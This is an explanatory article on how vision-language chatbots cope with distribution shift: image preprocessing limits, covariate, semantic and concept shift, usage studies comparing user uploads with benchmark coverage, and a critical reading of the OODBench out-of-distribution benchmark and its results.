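# How vision-language chatbots handle unfamiliar images and situations, and how this is measured

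## Vision-language chatbots and the meaning of distribution shift

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini all work this way. A user can, for example, attach a photo of a receipt and ask how much of the total was tax. Before release, the developer trains the model on a very large collection of images and text and tests it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. After release, users send whatever images they have. Researchers call the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives *distribution shift*. It is an old problem in machine learning and a common reason why systems do worse in use than in tests.

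### From photo to answer

The receipt photo loses information before any neural network runs, because phones take larger pictures than many models accept and the company's software shrinks them. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives the limits as 2,576 pixels on the long edge for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 for the others, with a further cap on the total area. A photo of 3840 × 2160 pixels reaches one of the older models at 1456 × 819, about a seventh of the original pixels. A line of print 30 pixels tall shrinks to about 11. In a worked example in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels is reduced to 924 × 1307, even though neither side exceeds the long-edge limit. By default, the software shrinks images without warning.

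Other companies set different limits on image size. OpenAI keeps an image at its original size by default for GPT-6 Astra, up to a very high ceiling, but an app developer can choose a cheaper setting that fits everything within 512 × 512 pixels. Google's *Media resolution* describes a similar setting for Gemini. The person uploading the photo usually doesn't know which setting applies, and it can matter a good deal. Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports that the older GPT-5.5 scored 65.2% with low detail and 79.0% with the automatic setting on a benchmark of college-level questions presented as images. This is one vendor's test of one model, though the direction of the result is unsurprising. Claude and OpenAI's models also don't receive the date and location metadata that a phone stores with a picture.

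The software then cuts the image into square patches, 28 pixels on a side for Claude and 32 for OpenAI's recent models. Cutting discards nothing, but from then on the model processes each patch as one unit, so an 11-pixel digit shares a patch with its neighbours.

The companies' guides stop at the patches, so the rest of the path is best followed in open models, whose insides researchers can inspect. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, assembled a VLM from three parts. The *vision encoder* E, with about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), turns the image x into a list of vectors, one per patch. The *adapter* P, with 50 million, converts each vector into the form that the language model expects. The *language model* f, with 743 billion, takes the converted vectors followed by the question q, exactly as if the patches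 were words:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here a is the answer, emb(q) is the question turned into vectors, and the semicolon means that one list follows the other. The language model then produces its answer one piece at a time. Lee and colleagues trained only the adapter, whereas most developers now train the encoder and the language model together. A few designs feed in the image another way, but the three-part description still fits most models in the research literature.

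Each part can lose information about the image. An encoder describes a patch using features that were useful in its training, so it may lose details that weren't. Adapters often merge patches to save computation. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined three open models. LLaVA passes on all 576 patch vectors, while Qwen2.5-VL merges them into 144 and Idefics2 into 64. Wrong answers tended to occur when a lot of information was lost from the part of the image that held the answer.

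At the last step, a model can have the information it needs and still not use it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. To find out where such errors come from, they trained a probe, a small classifier that checks whether a model's internal vectors contain evidence for the right answer. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, report a compatible finding from three models on twelve benchmarks. The right answer was readable midway through the language model but had little effect on the output until the final layers. Veikherman's team tested only two fairly small models, and only with questions about colour,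 material and shape. When a model reads fine print on a crumpled receipt, more information may well be lost at the earlier steps.

When the visual evidence is missing or unused, the language model still has its *prior*, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible answers before using the image. That prior is strong. Without the images, the system built by Lee and colleagues scored 42.3% on the benchmark MMMU-Pro, compared with 56.8% with the images and 12.2% for guessing. So if a tax line is unreadable, the model may still give a plausible amount of tax instead of an obviously broken answer.

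### Three ways the data can change

Let x stand for an input, meaning an image together with a question, and y for the right answer. The training distribution P_train(x, y) describes how often each pair occurs in the training data, and the deployment distribution P_deploy(x, y) describes how often it occurs in real use. Distribution shift means that the two differ. Either one splits into two factors:

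P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor is how often an input appears, and the second is which answer is correct for that input. The errors that result and the ways a developer can respond depend on which factor has changed.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a standard example, a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A chatbot might face this kind of shift when a user photographs a bus timetable in the dark through wet glass and asks when the next bus leaves. The photo looks unlike most timetables in the training data, but the correct answer is the same as it would be for a clear photo.

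In *semantic shift*, the new data contain categories that the training data lacked. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as P_train(y) = 0 for the new answers. For example, a user might photograph a phone that went on sale after the developer stopped collecting data and ask which model it is, when the correct name was nowhere in the training set. The formal definition is strict because it allows no overlap between the old and new categories, while real traffic mixes the two. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that new categories also bring new pictures, so P(x) changes as well.

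The remaining possibility is that P(y | x) changes. Suppose a user photographs a yoghurt pot and asks whether it can go in the city's household recycling. The city has changed its rules since the training data were collected, and the answer has gone from no to yes. Even if the photo were identical to one in the training set, the learned answer would be wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls this *concept shift*.

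Researchers agree more on the formulas for these shifts than on their names. Some count concept shift as a kind of semantic shift. Some use "label shift" for new categories, while others reserve it for a change in how common each answer is. When comparing papers, checking which factor changes is more reliable than going by the name.

Since x includes the question, an input can be unusual even when its picture is ordinary. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) altered the images, the language of the questions, or both to make 27 shifted versions of a small benchmark for the open model LLaVA. Both LLaVA models tested performed worse as the shift grew more severe.

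### Answering an unfamiliar input and noticing one

An input is *out of distribution* (OOD) when it is rare or absent under P_train. It is hard to establish that an input is OOD for a commercial chatbot, because companies seldom disclose their training data. A model can handle an OOD input well in two different ways. It can answer correctly anyway (*generalisation*), or it can identify the input as unfamiliar and withhold an answer (*detection*).

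*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates the contrast with a driving system trained on sunny roads. The system should still recognise a car in snow, but if a deer appears and the training data had no deer, it should reject the input instead of assigning the deer to an existing category. Yang and colleagues similarly want a food classifier to reject selfies. Work on classifiers mostly follows this division, using covariate shift to test generalisation and semantic shift to test detection.

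Out-of-distribution detection is harder to define for a chatbot, which has no fixed list of categories. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, describe how researchers redefined it as withholding an answer when the problem has no solution, for instance when a question does not fit the image or every option offered is wrong. Several leading open models of the time almost never withheld an answer in such cases.

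More recent models do at most a little better. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) gave eight open and three closed models ordinary photographs with questions that the photographs could not answer. When responding freely, the open models declined 11.4% of the time on average and the closed ones 16.3%. When the prompt asked instead whether the question was answerable, the open models flagged 78.0% of these cases and the closed ones 94.9%. This prompt does not solve the problem, because under it the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the questions that the picture did answer. The test also measures missing evidence, which is related to unfamiliarity but not the same. A model that declines every unanswerable question about a familiar street can still mistake a new phone for last year's model.

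Neither ability is enough to handle concept shift. The yoghurt pot looks familiar, so a detector that examines only the input has nothing to flag. However well the model reads difficult images, it needs newer information to apply a rule that changed after it was trained.

### The same model on a different mix

Overall accuracy can fall even when every kind of picture is one the model has met before. Suppose a VLM answers 95% of questions about clear product photos correctly and 60% of questions about blurred receipts. If receipts make up 10% of what users send, its overall accuracy is

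0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

Now a budgeting app adopts the chatbot, and receipts rise to half of all traffic:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

Accuracy has dropped by 14 points, even though the model is unchanged and is just as accurate on each kind of picture as before. This is a covariate shift because only the frequency of receipts has changed, not the correct answer for any given receipt.

The mix can also decide which of two models looks better. Take a second model that gets 90% on product photos and 75% on receipts:

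| Share of receipts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

A developer who tests on the first mix picks the first model. Once receipts pass a quarter of traffic, that is the wrong choice.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this situation *subpopulation shift* in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications. They treat the data as a mixture of groups, P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within group d and q_d is that group's share. In a subpopulation shift, only the shares change. Accuracy can differ widely between groups. For example, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Because an average would hide such differences, Koh and colleagues usually judge a model facing this kind of shift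 by its performance on its worst group.

A benchmark score is the same kind of average, with shares set by whoever chose the questions. It equals accuracy in use if the pictures within each group are alike in the benchmark and in use, and either the shares match those of real traffic or the model does equally well on every group. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) extends this to comparisons between two models, using a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1 instead of separate groups. The gap between two models on the benchmark can differ from their gap on the intended mix of questions by at most L × W. W is the distance between the two mixes, measured by how much of one would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn it into the other. L is the fastest rate at which one model's advantage over the other changes with difficulty. A close match therefore guarantees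 a small error, while a poor match allows a large one but doesn't prove that it occurs.

A developer who knows the accuracy for each group of pictures and the groups' new shares can quickly recalculate overall accuracy. This calculation can't account for a kind of picture that the benchmark never included, because there is no measured accuracy for it. It will also be wrong if the city has changed its recycling rules since the benchmark was written, because the benchmark will still count the old answer as correct.

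## What users upload, compared with what benchmarks test

A developer has to know the mix of pictures to recalculate a model's accuracy for it. Companies can measure the mix from their users' conversations, but these are private and little about them is published. Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) give one of the few detailed accounts in *From Images to Tasks*. They studied a random sample of 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which someone uploaded at least one image to Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, excluding business and school accounts. They then repeated the analysis on 23,413 ChatGPT conversations with image uploads from November 2024 and January 2025.

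### Describing images without looking at them

Automated systems first removed names, contact details and other personal information from the text of each conversation. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote two summaries from the transcript, each at most 50 words long. One gives the user's goal, and the other describes the image and the chatbot's task. The rest of the main analysis used only these summaries.

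Next, the researchers needed a list of the abilities that the tasks call for. They started from six categories in an earlier benchmark and had GPT-4o mini revise them over 50 batches of 200 sessions. The final list has ten:

| Capability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Count the items in a product display |
| Knowledge | Infer a material's properties from a scientific image |
| Text extraction | Extract the names from a scanned list |
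| Language generation | Translate a menu from Spanish to English |
| Reasoning | Work out cause and effect in a science diagram |
| Data analysis | Compare sales patterns in two graphs |
| Code generation | Fix the syntax errors in a piece of C code |
| Document processing | Extract the tables from a scanned contract |
| Image editing and generation | Remove the background from a product photo |
| Spatial awareness | Check how roads line up on a map |

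This list partly reflects the researchers' judgement. They ran the procedure six times on the Copilot data and merged similar category names by hand. Only one run produced all ten categories, and the others produced eight or nine.

GPT-4o mini then gave each session a main category and, where one applied, a second. Two people also labelled 200 of the sessions to check the model's labels. Ye and colleagues compared the labels using the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they have none in common. For example, two sets of two labels that share one label score 0.5. On average, the two people scored 0.78 against each other, and the model scored 0.76 and 0.77 against them. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. Its labels are good enough for comparing large groups of sessions, but they are uncertain for any single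 session.

To test whether the summaries lose information, people also labelled 200 sessions once from the full conversation and once from the summaries, and the two sets of labels scored 0.73 against each other. Ye and colleagues call this an "eyes-on" check, but it used only the text of the conversations, and no one looked at the images at any stage.

This protects users, but it also limits what the study can show. If someone uploads a photo of a mushroom and types only "What is this?", the summary can describe the mushroom only in the chatbot's words, so if the chatbot named the wrong species, the summary will too. The study also provides little information about what the pictures look like, and can't show how many were blurred or badly framed, how small the print was, or how unusual the objects were. It measures the frequency of each kind of task, which is one aspect of P(x) from the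 previous section, but not whether the chatbot's answers were right.

### What people ask for

Recognition and knowledge are the most common capabilities. The order below those two is unclear because Ye and colleagues give two conflicting sets of counts. Text extraction ranks third in one, with 7,136 sessions, and seventh in the other, with 3,804.

About 74% of sessions needed more than one capability. The most common pair, at 8.4% of sessions, was knowledge with language generation, as when a user uploads a syllabus and asks for exam questions. Recognition with reasoning came next at 8.1% and included a lot of schoolwork, such as calculating the impedance of a circuit from a diagram. More specific requests included turning screenshots of messages into a statement for a disability claim with the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and building a fantasy cricket game from pictures of its planned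 screens. The ten most common pairs made up 48% of all sessions, and rarer pairs made up about 27%.

Many uploads are pictures of text, such as code, spreadsheets and scanned worksheets. Two people reviewed 200 sessions and judged whether the user could reasonably have completed the task with text alone. On average, they judged that 30% of the tasks could not be, with a sampling margin of error of about six points either way.

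The other 70% still depend on the model's ability to read images. A student could have typed out a printed algebra problem, but if they send a photo instead, the model has to read it, and one misread exponent will make the answer wrong.

Typing is often not an option for blind people and people with low vision. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) describes a diary study in which such users asked an app called VisionPal 626 questions. They often began with "What is this?" and then asked about details such as ingredients or instructions. One participant used the app to confirm that he had come to the right doctor's office. Privacy filters and poor photos frequently ended conversations after the first question. A general sample of Copilot users probably contains few sessions like these, so a benchmark weighted to match it would give them little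 weight.

### Comparing benchmark tasks with real sessions

To find out whether benchmarks test what users ask for, Ye and colleagues took 253 benchmark papers from a public catalogue updated in May 2026. AI models split the benchmarks into 1,173 tasks and labelled those that involve still images with the same ten capabilities. The researchers then removed the tasks without still images and 17 very broad ones, which left 866 tasks.

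They then calculated a *supply-to-demand ratio* for each pair of capabilities:

S/D = (share of benchmark tasks that need the pair) ÷ (share of user sessions that need the pair)

Knowledge with language generation appears in 16 of the 866 benchmark tasks and 3,563 of the 42,617 sessions:

(16 / 866) ÷ (3,563 / 42,617) = 1.85% ÷ 8.36% = 0.22

For recognition with reasoning, the result is very different:

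(218 / 866) ÷ (3,437 / 42,617) = 25.2% ÷ 8.06% = 3.12

The ten most common pairs compare as follows:

| Pair of capabilities | Share of sessions | Benchmark tasks | S/D ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge + language generation | 8.4% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Recognition + reasoning | 8.1% | 218 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge + recognition | 7.8% | 85 | 1.26 |
| Recognition + language generation | 5.4% | 89 | 1.91 |
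| Knowledge + reasoning | 5.0% | 83 | 1.92 |
| Code generation + recognition | 3.9% | 3 | 0.09 |
| Data analysis + recognition | 2.7% | 9 | 0.39 |
| Text extraction + recognition | 2.3% | 40 | 2.00 |
| Text extraction + language generation | 2.1% | 8 | 0.43 |
| Code generation + reasoning | 2.0% | 2 | 0.11 |

This imbalance can distort an average score, as the share of receipts did earlier. If a model succeeds on 90% of recognition-and-reasoning tasks and 60% of knowledge-and-writing tasks, its average over these two pairs is 88% when weighted by benchmark tasks and 75% when weighted by user sessions.

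Writing code from images is the use that benchmarks neglect most. The two code pairs in the table have five benchmark tasks between them, such as recreating a plot or editing a web page's styling to match a screenshot. Users ask for whole programs, such as an app based on a design mockup. Long pieces of writing also get little testing. The matching benchmark tasks end with a short answer or explanation, while users want a finished report or policy document. With charts, benchmarks mostly test whether a model can read the values, while users also want calculations and recommendations. These gaps probably exist partly because a short answer is much easier to mark automatically than a report or an app.

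Text benchmarks have gaps too. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of language models, including summarising and reviewing work, but found benchmarks for only four.

The ratios tend to be too high because a benchmark task can have more labels than a session. A session has at most two labels and so counts towards at most one pair, while a task with four labels counts towards six. A ratio of 1 therefore does not mean that testing and use are exactly in balance. This bias makes the low ratios more convincing but a ratio like 1.26 hard to interpret.

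The benchmark labels are also uncertain. The two models that assigned them disagreed, at least in part, on 500 of the 864 tasks that both considered image tasks, and a third model decided. The catalogue may be incomplete too. Ye and colleagues cite Design2Code, a benchmark for generating front-end web code from images, but their description of the five matched code tasks doesn't seem to include it. A few missing benchmarks would not close the gap, however. Even with six tasks for code generation with recognition instead of three, the ratio would be only 0.18.

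### Same category, different questions

A high ratio doesn't guarantee that benchmarks test the particular things users ask for. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku. They built a tool for finding individual questions inside benchmarks because benchmark labels are too broad to show what is tested. Recognition with reasoning has the same problem. Its 218 benchmark tasks include visual puzzles and object counting, while Copilot users asked about circuit diagrams, geometry problems and database designs. A model could do well on the first group and poorly on the second, and you couldn't tell from the ratio of 3.12.

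Real users also tend to word their questions less completely and explicitly than benchmarks do, often relying on the picture to explain what they mean. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They kept 653 of 86,052 questions with images from Korean online communities and wrote a more explicit version of each. One person had posted a photo and asked how to remove "this". The explicit version specifies the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook.

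GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewritten ones, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano went from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search is of limited use to a model that hasn't worked out what the user is asking about. Letting GPT-5 search added 7.6 points to its score on the original questions, compared with 9.6 points from rewriting them.

Some of the improvement probably comes from information the rewritten questions add about the images, which leaves the model less to recognize, rather than from clearer wording. For example, one original question asks whether there are more than three baby dragons to find, and the rewritten version names the game, *Genshin Impact*. Choi and colleagues also removed questions that older models could already answer easily, so the gain may be smaller on everyday requests. And the questions come from forums, where people write for other people and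 may explain themselves differently than they would to a chatbot. Even so, a benchmark with only explicit questions is likely to overestimate how well a model handles vague ones.

### How image tasks differ from text tasks

Ye and colleagues also compared the image sessions with an equal number of text-only sessions. They summarised the users' goals in the same way and converted each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks were close together. They then used the text-only tasks to build a detector, which flags a task as OOD if it is too far from its nearest text-only neighbours.

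This detector flagged 76% of the image tasks, while one built from the image tasks flagged 43% of the text-only tasks. Image tasks therefore seem to cover a wider range. The difference remained when the researchers deleted words such as "photo" and "chart" from the summaries, and it also appeared in the ChatGPT sample (77% against 55%). A different test also pointed to a wider range for image tasks. In that test, a language model trained on summaries of image tasks predicted summaries of text-only tasks better than a model trained on text-only summaries predicted image-task summaries.

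The percentages depend heavily on the method. A second kind of detector, which flags items that are easy to separate from the rest, marked between 4% and 30% of the Copilot image tasks as OOD, depending on its settings. In the other direction, it flagged less than half a percent. With one of those settings, code generation had the highest share of flagged tasks among the ten capabilities, at 23.5%, compared with 11.6% for knowledge. So the image requests that differ most from ordinary text use include the ones that benchmarks test least.

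The detector compared summaries of image tasks with summaries of text-only tasks, and had no access to the images or to any VLM's training data. These figures therefore don't show that 76% of image tasks are OOD *for the model*. A request to name the breed of a golden retriever in a clear photo might look unusual next to text-only tasks, but a VLM's training data probably contain many labelled pictures of dogs. Conversely, "Translate this sign" sounds like an ordinary translation request even when the sign is in a script that is rare in the model's training data.

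### What has changed since 2024

The Copilot sample comes from soon after Microsoft added image features, and people's habits may have changed since. The newest large-scale figures are for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia made up 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026 and was the fastest-growing use. The share was above 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

The "multimedia" share covers creating and finding images and other media as well as analysing them, so it is not the share of messages with an uploaded image. It rose after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. The category may also leave out some uploads. If a student photographs a worksheet and asks for help, for example, the message could count as practical guidance instead.

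The ChatGPT sample that Ye and colleagues used has the same problem, since it doesn't separate uploaded images from generated ones. About 3% of its sessions contained an image of either kind. Image editing and generation was the most common main category in this sample but rare in the Copilot data, so the ChatGPT sample supports the list of capabilities more than their order. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most popular features* (2025) reports a ranking of the most-used features, with uploading an image first and generating one fourth, but gives no percentages. Public collections of users' images, such as VisionArena, come from people who visited a website to compare models, so they can't show what share of ordinary chatbot sessions include an uploaded image either.

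OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably undercounts technical work. OpenAI (2026) explained when it launched the series that the figures also exclude people who give their age as under 18 and anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training. The age limit probably removes many photos of homework.

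Within these limits, the mix of requests has changed. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Seeking information now has about the same share as writing, though *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports a smaller rise than earlier data indicated. Comparisons over time are therefore safer within a single release of the data.

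Nobody has published a breakdown showing whether requests with images followed the same trend. If knowledge with language generation had shrunk in proportion to writing as a whole, it would have fallen from 8.4% of image sessions to roughly 5.2%. With the same 16 benchmark tasks, its supply-to-demand ratio would rise from 0.22 to roughly 0.36, and benchmarks would still test it much less than people use it.

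## Deciding what is out of distribution when the training data are hidden

To test a chatbot on unfamiliar images, researchers must identify images that are unlike its training data, which is hard when those data are secret. They do know that the data cover much of the public web, so a picture that seems exotic, such as a photo of a rare orchid, may resemble many others in the training set.

Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring novelty against a chosen list of categories. In *Vision Also You Need*, for example, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat food photos as in distribution and pictures of scenery or textures as OOD. Their system prompts a VLM to suggest categories outside the list, then checks whether a picture matches one of those better than it matches any of the listed foods. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the food photos, it wrongly accepts 1.1% of the others. This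 is useful for an app that should handle only food. But the models behind it have probably been trained on many landscapes, so a picture outside the list can still closely resemble their training data.

### How OODBench chooses its pairs

Lin and colleagues released OODBench in February 2026 to find material that VLMs have not learned well. They reason that captions mostly describe the main subject of a picture, so models learn less about background objects and odd versions of familiar things, such as a cake shaped like a skateboard. OODBench therefore classifies pairs, each consisting of an image and a category of object in it, so the same photo of a living room can be in distribution for "sofa" and OOD for "book".

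To measure how strongly an image and a category go together, Lin and colleagues use *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) × p(c))] = log [p(c | x) / p(c)]

Here p(c) is how often captions mention the category overall, and p(c | x) is how often they mention it for an image like x. Suppose 1% of all captions mention a book. For close-ups of someone reading, 60% do, so the PMI is log(0.60 / 0.01) ≈ 4.1. For living rooms with a few books on a far shelf, 0.5% do, so the PMI is log(0.005 / 0.01) ≈ −0.7. The second value is negative, even though the books are in the image, because captions for such rooms mention books less often than captions do overall.

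Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for the whole web, but some models learn an approximation. One is CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. Its training is *contrastive*: the model receives an image with N candidate captions and has to pick out the real one from others drawn at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the real caption is

[p(c_i | x) / p(c_i)] ÷ Σ_k [p(c_k | x) / p(c_k)]

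A perfectly trained model has to assign exactly these probabilities, which means that its score f must have the form

f(x, c) = τ × PMI(x, c) + b(x)

where τ is a positive constant and b(x) depends only on the image. All categories for one image share the same b(x), so the category with the highest score also has the highest PMI. Real models only approximate this. The probabilities also describe the data that CLIP learned from, which are not the data behind GPT-4o or Gemini.

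Writing S(x, c) for the score, Lin and colleagues count a pair as an OOD candidate if either of these conditions holds:

- S(x, c) is below a threshold T, which they set at 0.05.
- Some other category has a higher score for the same image.

Read literally, the second condition classifies many objects as OOD. Only one category can rank first for each image, so if a street photo contains a car, a cyclist and a traffic light, at least two of the three are OOD. The threshold may have a similar effect. A value as low as 0.05 suggests that the scores are probabilities across the list of categories. These would add up to 1, so prominent objects would lower the scores of everything else in the picture.

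Lin and colleagues applied the rule twice, once with CLIP and once with a related model, BLIP-2. Pairs that only one model flagged form the easy set, with about 22,000 questions, and pairs that both flagged form the hard set, with about 18,000. People then checked a sample. The pictures come from four public datasets. COCO and LVIS contain everyday photos, while nuScenes and Cityscapes contain street scenes for research on self-driving cars.

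### What ten models scored

The model answers two questions about each pair, whether the image contains the object and whether it does *not*, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. The table compares accuracy on ordinary pairs, which the rule did not flag, and on the two OOD sets. The last column gives recall, which here is the share of objects in the hard set that the model reported as present.

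| Model | Ordinary pairs | Easy set | Hard set | Recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 30.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 70.2% |
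| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 49.6% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 71.0% |

Lin and colleagues appear to have swapped precision and recall for DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL. The accuracy they report fits only if the two values are switched, as they are in the table.

Accuracy was 22 to 33 points lower on the hard set than on ordinary pairs. Most of the models also missed far more objects in the hard set, where four of the ten missed more than half and even GPT-4o missed 29%.

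Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. On the hard set, it raised the accuracy of Gemini, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5 by about nine or ten points. It made little difference to LLaVA-NeXT and the two Qwen models, and it lowered the scores of the other four. GPT-4o's score also fell on ordinary pairs, from 92.0% to 78.1%.

Part of GPT-4o's loss probably comes from the marking, because a program looked only for "yes" or "no" in each reply. The published figures imply that, on ordinary pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed when the right answer was yes (96% to 93%) but fell from 88% to 63% when it was no. In one example, the question is whether the image does *not* contain a person. GPT-4o correctly describes cyclists and pedestrians but begins with "Yes, the image contains people", which the program would mark wrong. The program would also give credit for "No, the image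 does not contain a book" in reply to the negative question about a photo that contains one.

The models had difficulty counting even without a distribution shift. They gave the right number of objects 24% to 58% of the time on ordinary pairs and 20% to 43% on the hard set, with Gemini scoring highest on both. Another question asked whether the image had more of one object than of another, and a model earned the point only if it had also counted correctly. Scores ranged from 15% to 36% on ordinary pairs and from 12% to 28% on the hard set. GPT-4o scored 18 points lower on the hard set for recognising objects, 12 lower for counting and 6 lower for comparing, but most of its difficulty with numbers was already present on ordinary pairs.

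All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the much stronger models that people use in late 2026. Lin and colleagues argue that making models bigger won't fix the problem. Their main evidence is that the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion version on hard pairs from three of the four datasets, but comparing two sizes of one old model isn't enough to settle the question.

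### Hard or unfamiliar?

OODBench consists of pairs that two models scored low, possibly because the object is unlike anything in their training data. But the object may instead be tiny, half hidden or ambiguous, or someone may have mislabelled the photo. These other causes could matter a lot for LVIS, which labels small and specific items such as sunglasses in a baseball photo. GPT-4o scored 93% on ordinary pairs from both COCO and LVIS, but on the hard pairs it scored 71% for COCO and only 42% for LVIS. Small items are harder to see, and captions probably mention them less often, so the scores alone can't separate rarity from difficulty.

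The images show ordinary scenes, such as a living room with books on a shelf, and many open VLMs trained on COCO photos. The way the pairs were selected also made poor results likely for some models. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, uses a version of CLIP as its vision encoder, so it may struggle with pairs that CLIP scores badly, whatever the rest of its training data contained.

Lin and colleagues anticipated this objection and tried to show statistically that the pairs are OOD. They applied their rule to COCO's training photos. For each of 50 open models, they then checked all the text that accompanied those photos in the model's training data, including captions and conversations. If none of a photo's text mentioned the flagged object, they counted the pair as OOD for that model. For 49 of the models, mentions were found for at most 5% of the pairs, even allowing for sampling error. They estimate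 from this that at least 89% of comparable models would pass the same test. With a limit of 2%, only 27 models pass and the estimate falls to 39%.

This audit is the best evidence they have, but it covers only what people wrote about particular photos. It suggests that nobody trained the models to look for books in that particular living room, but the models may have seen thousands of other rooms with captions that mention books. The estimate also treats the 50 models as independent, although 13 of them are different sizes of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5. Those two families are the only ones among the ten models in the table above that the audit included.

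The benchmark uses a separate part of COCO, so Lin and colleagues also checked whether the flagged pairs from the two parts were similar. The pairs were similar, as one would expect from applying the same rule to two samples of the same dataset. Lin and colleagues did not extend this check to the driving datasets.

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can audit GPT-4o or Gemini in this way, so Lin and colleagues infer from the models' accuracy that the pairs are OOD for them too. Accuracy fell more between the ordinary and OOD questions than in any of 2,000 random reshufflings of them, and the fall was similar in size to that of the two InternVL models. However, any set of difficult questions would produce a significant fall. It is also circular to use the fall as evidence that the pairs are OOD and then explain the fall by saying that the pairs are OOD.

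The design has a similar circularity. Lin and colleagues tried one to four scoring models and settled on two, partly because most of the VLMs did worst on the resulting pairs. They took this as a sign that those pairs were closest to being truly OOD. The choice of scoring models mattered less, as replacing one or both changed the accuracy of four VLMs by at most 2.2 points.

Lin and colleagues' most useful check compares OODBench with examples that are hard for another reason: objects in COCO photos that YOLOv8, an object detector, detected with low confidence. Of the 5,079 hard-set pairs from COCO, 206 were among these objects, or about 4% (the paper prints 0.0406%). Across nine models, accuracy fell by 6 to 33 points on the detector's examples and by 12 to 28 points on the OODBench pairs. Models that did better on one set tended to do worse on the other, but with only nine models this could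 be chance.

The two sets clearly differ, but that may only mean that different things are difficult for a detector and an image-text model. It doesn't establish that either set lies outside the training data. It is safer to read OODBench as a measure of how often a VLM overlooks an object that isn't the picture's main subject, which is useful to know whether or not such objects are OOD.

### Other ways to establish novelty

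When a training set is public, researchers can count what is in it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests and looked for them in five public training sets, the largest with about 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the caption contained the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the image. Both checks are necessary because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image shared none of the concepts.

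The accuracy of CLIP models rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples n:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

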